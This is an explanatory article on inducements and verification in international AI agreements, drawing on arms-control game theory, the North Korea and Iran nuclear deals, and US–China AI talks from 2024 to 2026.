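# Inducements and Verification in International Agreements on AI Capabilities

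## What states promise, pay for and check

International agreements on AI capabilities are arrangements in which states limit or steer the artificial intelligence (AI) that they, or other states, can build and use. A state that wants such a limit has two main tools, inducements and verification. An inducement is a benefit, such as AI chips, cloud access or relief from sanctions, offered in return for a promise or an act. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Governments have used both for about a century in agreements on warships, missiles and nuclear material, and much of the thinking about AI draws on that experience.

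### Why states want limits, and why none wants to go first

A government may want to hold back a rival's AI simply to stay ahead, but Harack and colleagues list reasons that both sides could share. An AI arms race would use up money that both would rather spend elsewhere. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military lead has a motive to attack while it still can. Accidents and misuse also cross borders. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that if someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can spread far beyond the place where the model runs.

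Stopping alone is still unattractive because other countries can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause in AI development in which a country with a six-month lead halts and the follower draws level after twelve months. Catching up takes longer than six months because about four fifths of the follower's early progress comes from learning the leader's methods, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

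A pause by both countries can last beyond that point, and most of its benefit comes from the extra time. In Gan's scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. A twelve-month pause lowers the risk to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both countries do. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7%. The inputs are assumptions rather than estimates, and the 7% depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its development. If the follower must still complete its own, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%.

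Gan also scores the four possible outcomes for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0. A country that advances in secret while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. Each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does (3.2 against 2.5 if the rival waits, 1.0 against 0.6 if it advances), so both end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement is meant to move both countries from a race to mutual restraint and keep them there.

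### Why agreements tend to fix on compute

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that fits in a file. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, explains that negotiators can write a limit in either unit.

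Sastry and colleagues use their own judgement to rate each ingredient on four properties: how easily an outsider can detect it, whether its holder can keep others from using it, how well it can be measured, and how few suppliers it has.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
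| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Computing power is easier to track and restrict than data, algorithms or model weights, mostly for physical reasons. By early 2024 a large AI cluster held tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and filled a building the size of several football fields. A chip also has a finite output, so two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of data, an algorithm or a set of weights can make another at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to one encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated in very few companies. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification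 of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

The same properties make compute a convenient inducement. A government can count chips, deliver them in instalments, or refuse to sell them. Algorithms are less suitable because a government can hardly take one back after selling it.

Compute is still only a proxy for capability, which is what states worry about, and it becomes a less accurate one over time as better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around limits on training compute, concedes that models trained at its strict limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", than models of that size were when it was written. Some specialised systems, including military ones,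 need little compute.

States can instead test the models themselves. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one requires a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and doubt may remain.

That problem also applies to chips, but it is smaller. Declared compute is the chips and data centres that a state has reported to the other parties, and undeclared compute is what it has kept hidden. The other parties can check a specific claim about declared chips, for instance by location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Because the world's stock of chips is finite and roughly known, every chip that a state accounts for also leaves fewer for a secret programme. Secret chip production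 would undermine this accounting, and data centres hidden underground or inside other industrial buildings, or training spread over many small sites, might do so too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also stresses that finding a data centre is far from knowing what its owner does with it.

### Four features that people run together

When someone calls an agreement "strong", they may mean any of four things.

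A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a non-binding agreement is a political commitment that a state can drop without breaking the law. Either kind can include verification or lack it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' doubt that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments, but it provided for inspectors in Iran's civilian nuclear plants.

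Agreements also differ in whether their terms are reciprocal. In the Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars, the great powers all accepted limits on their large warships. In an asymmetric agreement, the parties give different things, such as chips from one side and restraint or information from the other. Asymmetric agreements can involve heavy inspection. The Treaty of Versailles disarmed only Germany, and Allied officers supervised the disarmament on German soil, while the naval treaties had no inspectors.

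Benefits also differ in whether they can be withdrawn. Suppose a state offers 100,000 chips in exchange for a promise. If it ships them all at signing, it has nothing left to withhold. If it ships a tenth of them each quarter, or rents out the same computing power from data centres it controls, it can stop as soon as it finds a violation. Any of these arrangements could be part of a formal treaty or an informal agreement, with or without inspectors.

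### When keeping a promise pays

A small calculation shows how payment and checking work together. It uses an inspection game, a model in which an inspector checks on a party that may have an interest in breaking the rules (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*). By the usual test, given in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

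Let G be the gain from cheating, B the benefit that a cheater loses if caught, S any further penalty, and p the chance that the other side catches the cheater in time to deny the gain. A state that complies keeps what it has, so count that as zero. A state that cheats gets G with probability 1 − p, and loses B + S with probability p. Compliance pays as long as

(1 − p)G − p(B + S) ≤ 0, which is the same as p ≥ G / (G + B + S).

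If, for illustration, G = 30, B = 10 and S = 5, then p must be at least 30/45, or two thirds. If the paying state doubles the benefit to 20, the requirement falls to 30/55, or about 55%. A larger benefit can therefore make up for some weakness in inspection, but it cannot replace inspection. At p = 0 the cheater never loses anything, so no inducement deters cheating.

B also counts only to the extent that the paying state can take it back. If all the chips were delivered at signing and cannot be recovered, B drops out of the formula and p must reach 30/35, or 86%, even though the chips may have cost the sender just as much.

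So far the cheater who is caught has lost the gain. Now let the cheater keep it. Cheating then yields G for certain, less B + S if the other side finds out, and compliance pays only if

p(B + S) ≥ G.

With the original numbers, the left side is at most 15, when detection is certain, and the right side is 30. Doubling the benefit raises that maximum to 25, which is still too low. In the intermediate case, where discovery takes away half the gain, the condition is p ≥ 30 / (15 + 10 + 5) = 1, so detection would have to be certain.

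Much of AI is close to the second case. Inspectors who find an illegal enrichment plant can watch its owner dismantle it, but if they find an illegal training run after it has finished, the weights may already be on drives in other places, and the state cannot convincingly show that it has destroyed every copy. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Inspectors therefore have to find the violation before or during training, which is why the definition of p includes the words "in time". Failing that, the benefit and penalty at stake must together be worth more than the capability, and that total must be large if the state believes the capability to be decisive.

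The danger is usually called breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain a forbidden capability before others can respond. Gan's model is about how long it takes others to respond. If one country advances secretly and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only the value of an open race. In the terms used here, the gain from undetected cheating is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and the loss if detected is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

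The low figure of 32% deserves some suspicion, because a country that tried to break out would still succeed about two times in three. The agreement holds only if the country decides the gamble is not worth it, and to reach that decision it must value the outcomes roughly as the model assumes. A government that overrates its own secrecy, or values winning more than the model assumes, would go ahead.

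### Joining is a separate decision from complying

Before a state weighs complying with an agreement against cheating on it, it decides whether to join by comparing the agreement with having none. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the point that in nuclear talks, how to enforce a deal becomes a question only once both sides are open to one, which they may not be.

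An inducement can affect both whether a state signs an agreement and whether it complies, though not equally. A large upfront payment may persuade a state to negotiate and sign, but it does nothing for compliance because the state keeps the money either way. Payments that continue only while inspectors are satisfied encourage both, but a state that expects the payer to find a pretext for stopping them will value them less when deciding whether to sign.

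More verification can deter cheating but also discourage countries from joining, because it makes membership more expensive. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would detect a secret programme. In the example, when the follower needs twelve months to catch up, deterring cheating takes at least 0.032 detections a month, and each country's gain from cooperating covers the cost of at most 0.056. An agreement is therefore possible at first. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started later needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. It would take 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. Because this leaves less time to respond, deterrence requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries would pay. If monitoring cost half as much, they could continue for 31.8 months, and if it cost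 twice as much, they would never begin.

By the same figures, making a breakout unlikely to succeed takes far more monitoring than deterring one. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10% at the outset, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month by Gan's formula. That is six times the deterrent minimum and more than three times what either country would pay for. The most monitoring they would pay for leaves a determined cheater with roughly an even chance of success.

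### The transparency-security tradeoff

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, but historically the larger drawback has been what inspectors see. The information a state gives about its own activities, called transparency, can prove that the state is keeping its word, but it can also help an enemy attack it or steal from it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms.

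In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret, and another can watch it and respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. For a deal to work, the watched state must be open enough that cheating would probably be detected, which they call the transparency requirement. But openness also improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict. Past a certain point, the watcher would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal, and the watched state, foreseeing this, will not open up that far. The security requirement is that openness stay within this limit. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements.

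They show that a deal is always possible where inspection reveals nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the watched state can open itself to inspection until detection is certain. In the calculation above, certain detection was not enough if the cheater kept the gain. The results differ because their perfect inspectors notice the attempt as it begins, when the other state can still respond exactly as it would have done with no agreement. A cheater keeps the whole gain when inspectors discover the capability only after it exists.

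Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites were mainly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded his life. The United States was seeking his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the tradeoff between transparency and security. Nobody can test that claim, but the captured recordings of Saddam's meetings that they cite support their account of his motives.

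Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval treaties avoided this problem because battleships took years to build in open yards and ordinary spies could count them.

Careful design can ease the tradeoff between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The treaty the superpowers signed in 1987 allowed much narrower access. Its verification measures included a sensor at a factory exit that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing anything about the other missiles made there.

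Coe and Vaynman argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends on what is being limited and what else is nearby. Inspections must be more intrusive to catch a small activity that a state can carry out quickly at many sites, or one that looks like civilian work. Each inspection is also more dangerous if secrets are kept at the same site. Large AI data centres are conspicuous and fairly few, but it is harder to tell what they are used for, since the same chips may serve a bank and an army on the same day. States also want to keep the civilian uses, a dilemma that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces across military technology in general.

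Harack and colleagues apply the tradeoff to AI and treat it as the central political challenge for some agreements. For example, inspectors who could find every chip at its declared address would be well placed to detect cheating, but a military that depends on those chips will not give a rival what amounts to a target list. They advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections expose less. The tradeoff is most severe for rules about what data centres may compute and rules for AI-enabled weapons, and they judge the weapons rules much harder to verify.

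Theft is a second hazard, and a more serious one than in older arms control, because an inspector with full access to a model's weights or training code could leave with a copy, which was not possible with a battleship. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that current checks would require so much openness that they could speed the transfer of technology between rivals and intensify the race they were meant to slow.

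Coe and Vaynman name three things that relieve the pressure. A third party can inspect and report only whether the state is complying, if both sides trust it to be neutral and to keep spies out. Better sensors can let a state check from outside, as satellites did for missile silos. Open societies are easier to monitor without their cooperation. For AI, many researchers hope hardware can serve as the third party, with a chip or a device beside it that would confirm compliance and disclose nothing else. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed about whether such devices are feasible between states. The most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it cannot be done.

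## The Iran and North Korea nuclear deals

The United States offered two hostile and much weaker states economic benefits in return for limits on their nuclear programmes. In 1994 it promised North Korea reactors and fuel oil, and in 2015 it joined other powers in giving Iran relief from sanctions. Each deal limited only one side's nuclear work, and neither was a treaty. They differed most in the scope of inspections. Inspectors monitored a handful of plants in North Korea, while those in Iran tracked uranium from the mine to the storage cylinder.

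### North Korea's freeze, 1994 to 2002

North Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let them examine two waste sites that might have shown how much it had separated. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration was weighing a strike on the site when talks resumed.

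The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) sets out the terms of the deal. The United States would organise a consortium to build light-water reactors with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. In return, it would freeze its small reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, and would dismantle them once the new reactors were complete. The United States preferred light-water reactors because North Korea would have to import their fuel and would find it harder to divert plutonium from them.

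The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, calls the accord an executive agreement, one that a president makes without a Senate vote. The freeze on North Korea's nuclear program began at once, but the report notes that inspectors would only "eventually" account for all of the country's nuclear material. North Korea had to let inspectors examine its past nuclear activities when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before key nuclear components arrived.

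Until then, IAEA staff stayed at Yongbyon and monitored the frozen plants with seals and cameras, so they would quickly have noticed a restart. North Korea did not let them measure the plutonium in the used fuel, and they had no right to search the rest of the country. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that there was a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The framework had no procedure for inspecting a suspected site, so Washington negotiated a visit separately, alongside a large donation of food. Its team found empty tunnels.

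The United States was late in delivering its side of the bargain. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange money for the reactors and the oil. Less than three weeks later, the Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won both houses of Congress. Congress repeatedly approved too little money for the oil, and shipments fell behind schedule. Washington eased most trade sanctions only in 2000, although the agreement called for lower barriers within three months. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, though the target for finishing them was 2003. Some of the delay had other causes, including disputes over cost with South Korea and Japan, and a North Korean submarine that ran aground on the South's coast in 1996.

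By that summer American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was buying centrifuge equipment, which would give it a second route to the bomb. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a process called enrichment. The framework named only plutonium plants, but it committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. In October an American envoy, James Kelly, raised the matter in Pyongyang. His team heard Kang Sok Ju, the official who had signed the framework, admit to the programme. North Korea later denied that he had.

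The consortium stopped oil shipments in November 2002. By the end of December, North Korea had broken the seals and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

American officials became less sure in 2007 how far the enrichment effort had gone, but in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American physicist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, so the cheating was probably real. The response still looks poor, because the CIA did not expect the enrichment plant to produce bomb material before the mid-2000s, while the plutonium at Yongbyon was ready to use. Once the oil stopped, North Korea had little left to lose by using that plutonium.

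### What Iran gave up, and for what

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. The deal restricted each component of Iran's enrichment programme separately.

| | Before | Limit | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years for the 5,060 |
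| Enrichment level | Up to 20%, until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |

Nuclear power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons use about 90%. Iran agreed to fill the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, which closed the plutonium route to a weapon.

Iran received sanctions relief only after inspectors had confirmed that it had taken the agreed steps. Under the deal's *Annex 5 Implementation Plan*, American waivers took effect on 16 January 2016, at the same time as the IAEA-verified measures. By then Iran had sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It could now sell oil to Europe again and draw on tens of billions of dollars that foreign banks had frozen. However, the United States kept its own ban on most trade with Iran, and the president had to renew the waivers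 every few months. Large European banks stayed away because they feared the sanctions would return, so Iran benefited less than the deal's text suggested.

### Breakout time

The negotiators judged these limits by breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it.

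The logic is easy to reproduce. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Suppose that one bomb needs 25 kg of uranium at 90%, and that each of the 5,060 centrifuges does 0.9 units of work a year, a reasonable estimate for Iran's oldest model, for a total of about 4,550 units a year. If the centrifuges run perfectly and no time is lost rearranging them, the standard formula for separative work gives the following times.

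| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,500 kg | 4,800 units | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 830 kg | 1,200 units | 3 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 60 units | 5 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done at low enrichment levels, so a cap on centrifuges achieves little if the state can stockpile partly enriched uranium. Iran was allowed 300 kg of a uranium compound, which contains about 200 kg of uranium, a quarter of what the second row requires. Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to make the rest of the material for its first bomb.

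Breakout time measures how long other governments would have to respond. In the compliance calculation above, detection counted only if it came in time, and a year is long enough for sanctions or an attack, while five days may not be. The measure excludes the additional months needed to build the weapon itself, and it assumes that the state uses plants the inspectors know about.

Breakout time also depends on what engineers have learned. Years after the American withdrawal, State Department officials expected that even a full return to the limits would leave a breakout time of less than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) attributes this to the knowledge Iran had gained by running more sophisticated centrifuges. Even if Iran had put those machines into storage, its engineers would still have known how to build and run them.

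### Strict inspection without a treaty

Inspectors under the non-binding 2015 Iran deal had more access than the binding NPT usually provides. They could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz daily and had instruments there that measured enrichment continuously. The deal also allowed them to monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and the production of uranium ore concentrate for 25, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed its own hidden supply of centrifuges and uranium.

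The Iran deal set a timetable for access to sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first explain its suspicion and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to resolve the concern. If they did not agree, a commission made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The commission could decide with five of its eight votes, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China together.

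Critics objected that 24 days is long enough to clean up a site. This worry is fair for computer modelling or tests with ordinary explosives, but much less so for work with uranium, because uranium particles cling to surfaces. In 2019 inspectors found them at a warehouse in Tehran that Iran had already emptied.

The procedure for withdrawing sanctions relief was just as unusual. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the Iran deal and created this procedure, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach to the Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return.

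Some of this strictness came from the legally binding safeguards agreement that Iran already had with the IAEA under the NPT. The deal added further rights, which were the first to be lost when it failed.

### From compliance to war

Until May 2018 the IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was keeping its uranium stock, enrichment level and centrifuges within the limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its ceiling of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and shipped the surplus abroad. The agency said it had visited every place it needed to see. Sceptics answered that it had never used the 24-day procedure to test Iran's public refusal to open its military sites. Early in 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive which showed that Iran had kept the records of its old weapons programme. None of this breached the limits on enrichment.

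President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He complained that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and allied militias. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, while the Europeans tried and failed to keep trade going. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021, then ended the inspectors' extra access, and began enriching to 60% that April. By June 2025 it held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, PBS described this as enough for as many as ten bombs. American intelligence estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

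The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, over questions about undeclared nuclear work that had been unresolved for more than six years. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback procedure, which restored UN sanctions on 28 September. Iran then said it would suspend a new inspection arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China maintain that the three countries never validly triggered snapback, as the UW Law Library's *UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains. The United States had tried and failed to use the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal.

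A second American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026 and led to a new bargain in June. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the terms. Iran agreed to settle the fate of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end all sanctions and promptly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August. The two sides set 60 days to negotiate the rest, including any limits on enrichment. The bargain reversed the order of 2015, when inspection came before sanctions relief. The oil licence was already in force when an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan to let inspectors into the bombed sites. *The U.S.-Iran MoU* (Lincy and Caves, 2026) called the result an economic windfall for Iran with little demanded in return.

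The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, and the 60 days ran out in August without a nuclear deal. By then the two countries were fighting again and were not holding talks, as the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) records. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, complained that Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period. By early November the United States and Iran had quietly resumed negotiations, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). That month the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material.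 Iran had declared the plant the day before the 2025 bombing began, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit it on the day of the first strikes.

### Would a treaty have saved the Iran deal?

There is a good case that ratifying the Iran deal as a treaty would have helped it last. Trump could end American participation by ceasing to waive sanctions, and opponents had warned Iran before the deal was reached that the next president could do so. Leaving a ratified treaty usually requires formal notice and damages a government's reputation more. Banks and oil companies might also have trusted the sanctions relief more and invested sooner, which would have given Iran more to lose and Western firms an interest in preserving the deal.

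States also leave or violate treaties, though. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although the Senate had approved both. North Korea left the NPT, and Iran is obstructing inspections that the NPT obliges it to accept. A treaty with Iran would also have needed 67 votes in the Senate in 2015, when only 42 senators voted to block a resolution against the deal. Insisting on a treaty would most likely have meant no deal. A treaty vote would have shown that the deal lacked durable majority support in the United States, but it would not have created that support.

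### Does verification buy only time?

The other claim is that verification without lasting political support secures only a delay. Both histories fit this claim. Inspectors worked at Yongbyon for eight years and in Iran for more than two before the withdrawal. Their reports were accurate, but both deals collapsed for reasons that had little to do with the inspected plants. Even with full Iranian compliance, the main limits would have expired by 2031. *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, published by FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, argues on these grounds that the air strikes set Iran back further than diplomacy had.

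Still, some of what the deals achieved outlasted them. North Korea had been building two large reactors that could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but they decayed during the freeze and it never finished them. Iran never got back the 11 tonnes of uranium it had sent to Russia. Inspections also gave the IAEA knowledge of Iran's uranium that was lost because of the 2025 strikes. Before the strikes, the agency could state the size of Iran's most dangerous stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. By April 2026, nobody could verify where all of it was, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Hunt for Iran's Uranium Hindered by Monitoring Disruption* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* concludes that attacks cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb, and that a verifiable deal with clear benefits for Iran has the best chance of ending its desire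 for one.

The claim therefore holds for limits a state can reverse, such as a cap on enrichment, but it is too pessimistic about steps that are hard to undo. That is a reason to ask for the hard-to-undo steps first.

### What does not carry over to AI

Inspectors can weigh uranium, and its enrichment level gives some indication of its purpose, since 60% enrichment is far above what ordinary power generation needs. AI chips have many civilian uses and no such marker, so inspectors would need some check on how chips are used as well as a count of them.

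A state can also give up uranium in a way that others can confirm, by shipping it out or diluting it, but there is no equivalent for model weights because they are so easy to copy. An illegal training run leaves nothing like the uranium dust that inspectors can find in an emptied building, so a 24-day wait for access would matter far more than it does in nuclear inspections.

A breakout time for AI would also be harder to keep up to date. Physics fixes the amount of work needed to enrich uranium, so what Iran's engineers learned about centrifuges shortened its breakout time only by making the machines better. In AI, better algorithms reduce the amount of work needed.

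The United States offered North Korea oil and reactors chosen because they were hard to misuse, and it offered Iran money and trade. By contrast, a government that offers advanced chips in exchange for restraint in AI supplies the main input to the capability it wants to limit.

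## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

In their official talks on AI, the United States and China have avoided this problem by offering each other no inducements for restraint. Since May 2024, the two governments have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue, and promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. These commitments are non-binding, include no inspections, and do not limit how much AI either country can build.

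| Meeting | Outcome on AI | How the two accounts compare |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Each side stressed its own complaints |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | They match |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for talks between the governments | The American version was more specific |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | They match, except on the technology's name and the date of the next exchange |
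| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | The pledge comes from the American side, and Xi's reported remarks on AI were more general |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The American team wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Chinese team wanted the United States to lift its export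 controls on chips. In separate accounts afterwards, Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions.

Biden and Xi had more success in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to change anything to do so, and each would have kept to this policy without the other's agreement. The United States had already adopted it in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

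The compliance formula from the first section shows why the Lima statement did not need inspectors. A leader who lets software decide on nuclear war gives up control of his gravest decision and gains little in return, so the gain from cheating, G, is zero or less, and the required chance of detection is zero. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the AI systems that might inform it, such as software that analyses radar and satellite data for signs of an attack. If a human acted on a false warning from such software, the decision would still be under human control in the sense that Biden and Xi affirmed.

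### Beijing and the return of the talks

A new American model gave the governments a reason to try again. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could protect their systems, but none were Chinese, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon and pose similar risks. He also thought China had become a better partner for such talks since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

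President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Afterwards US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

A protocol of the kind Bessent described would oblige the two sides to do more than meet, which is all a dialogue requires. It would also be awkward for China, because almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone, including the groups Bessent had in mind, can download them and remove their safeguards. China could hardly keep its most capable models from those groups without changing how its companies release them.

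### What the Washington summit agreed

Bessent raised the incident channel in talks with Chinese trade officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that threaten national security. The summit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results.

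Item seven of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) commits the two governments to setting up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words but wrote "super intelligence", or SI, wherever the Chinese text had "AI", and set the next exchange "by" November. It added in its fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but in the White House text it simply means AI, so the dialogue's name does not show that the governments plan to discuss such systems.

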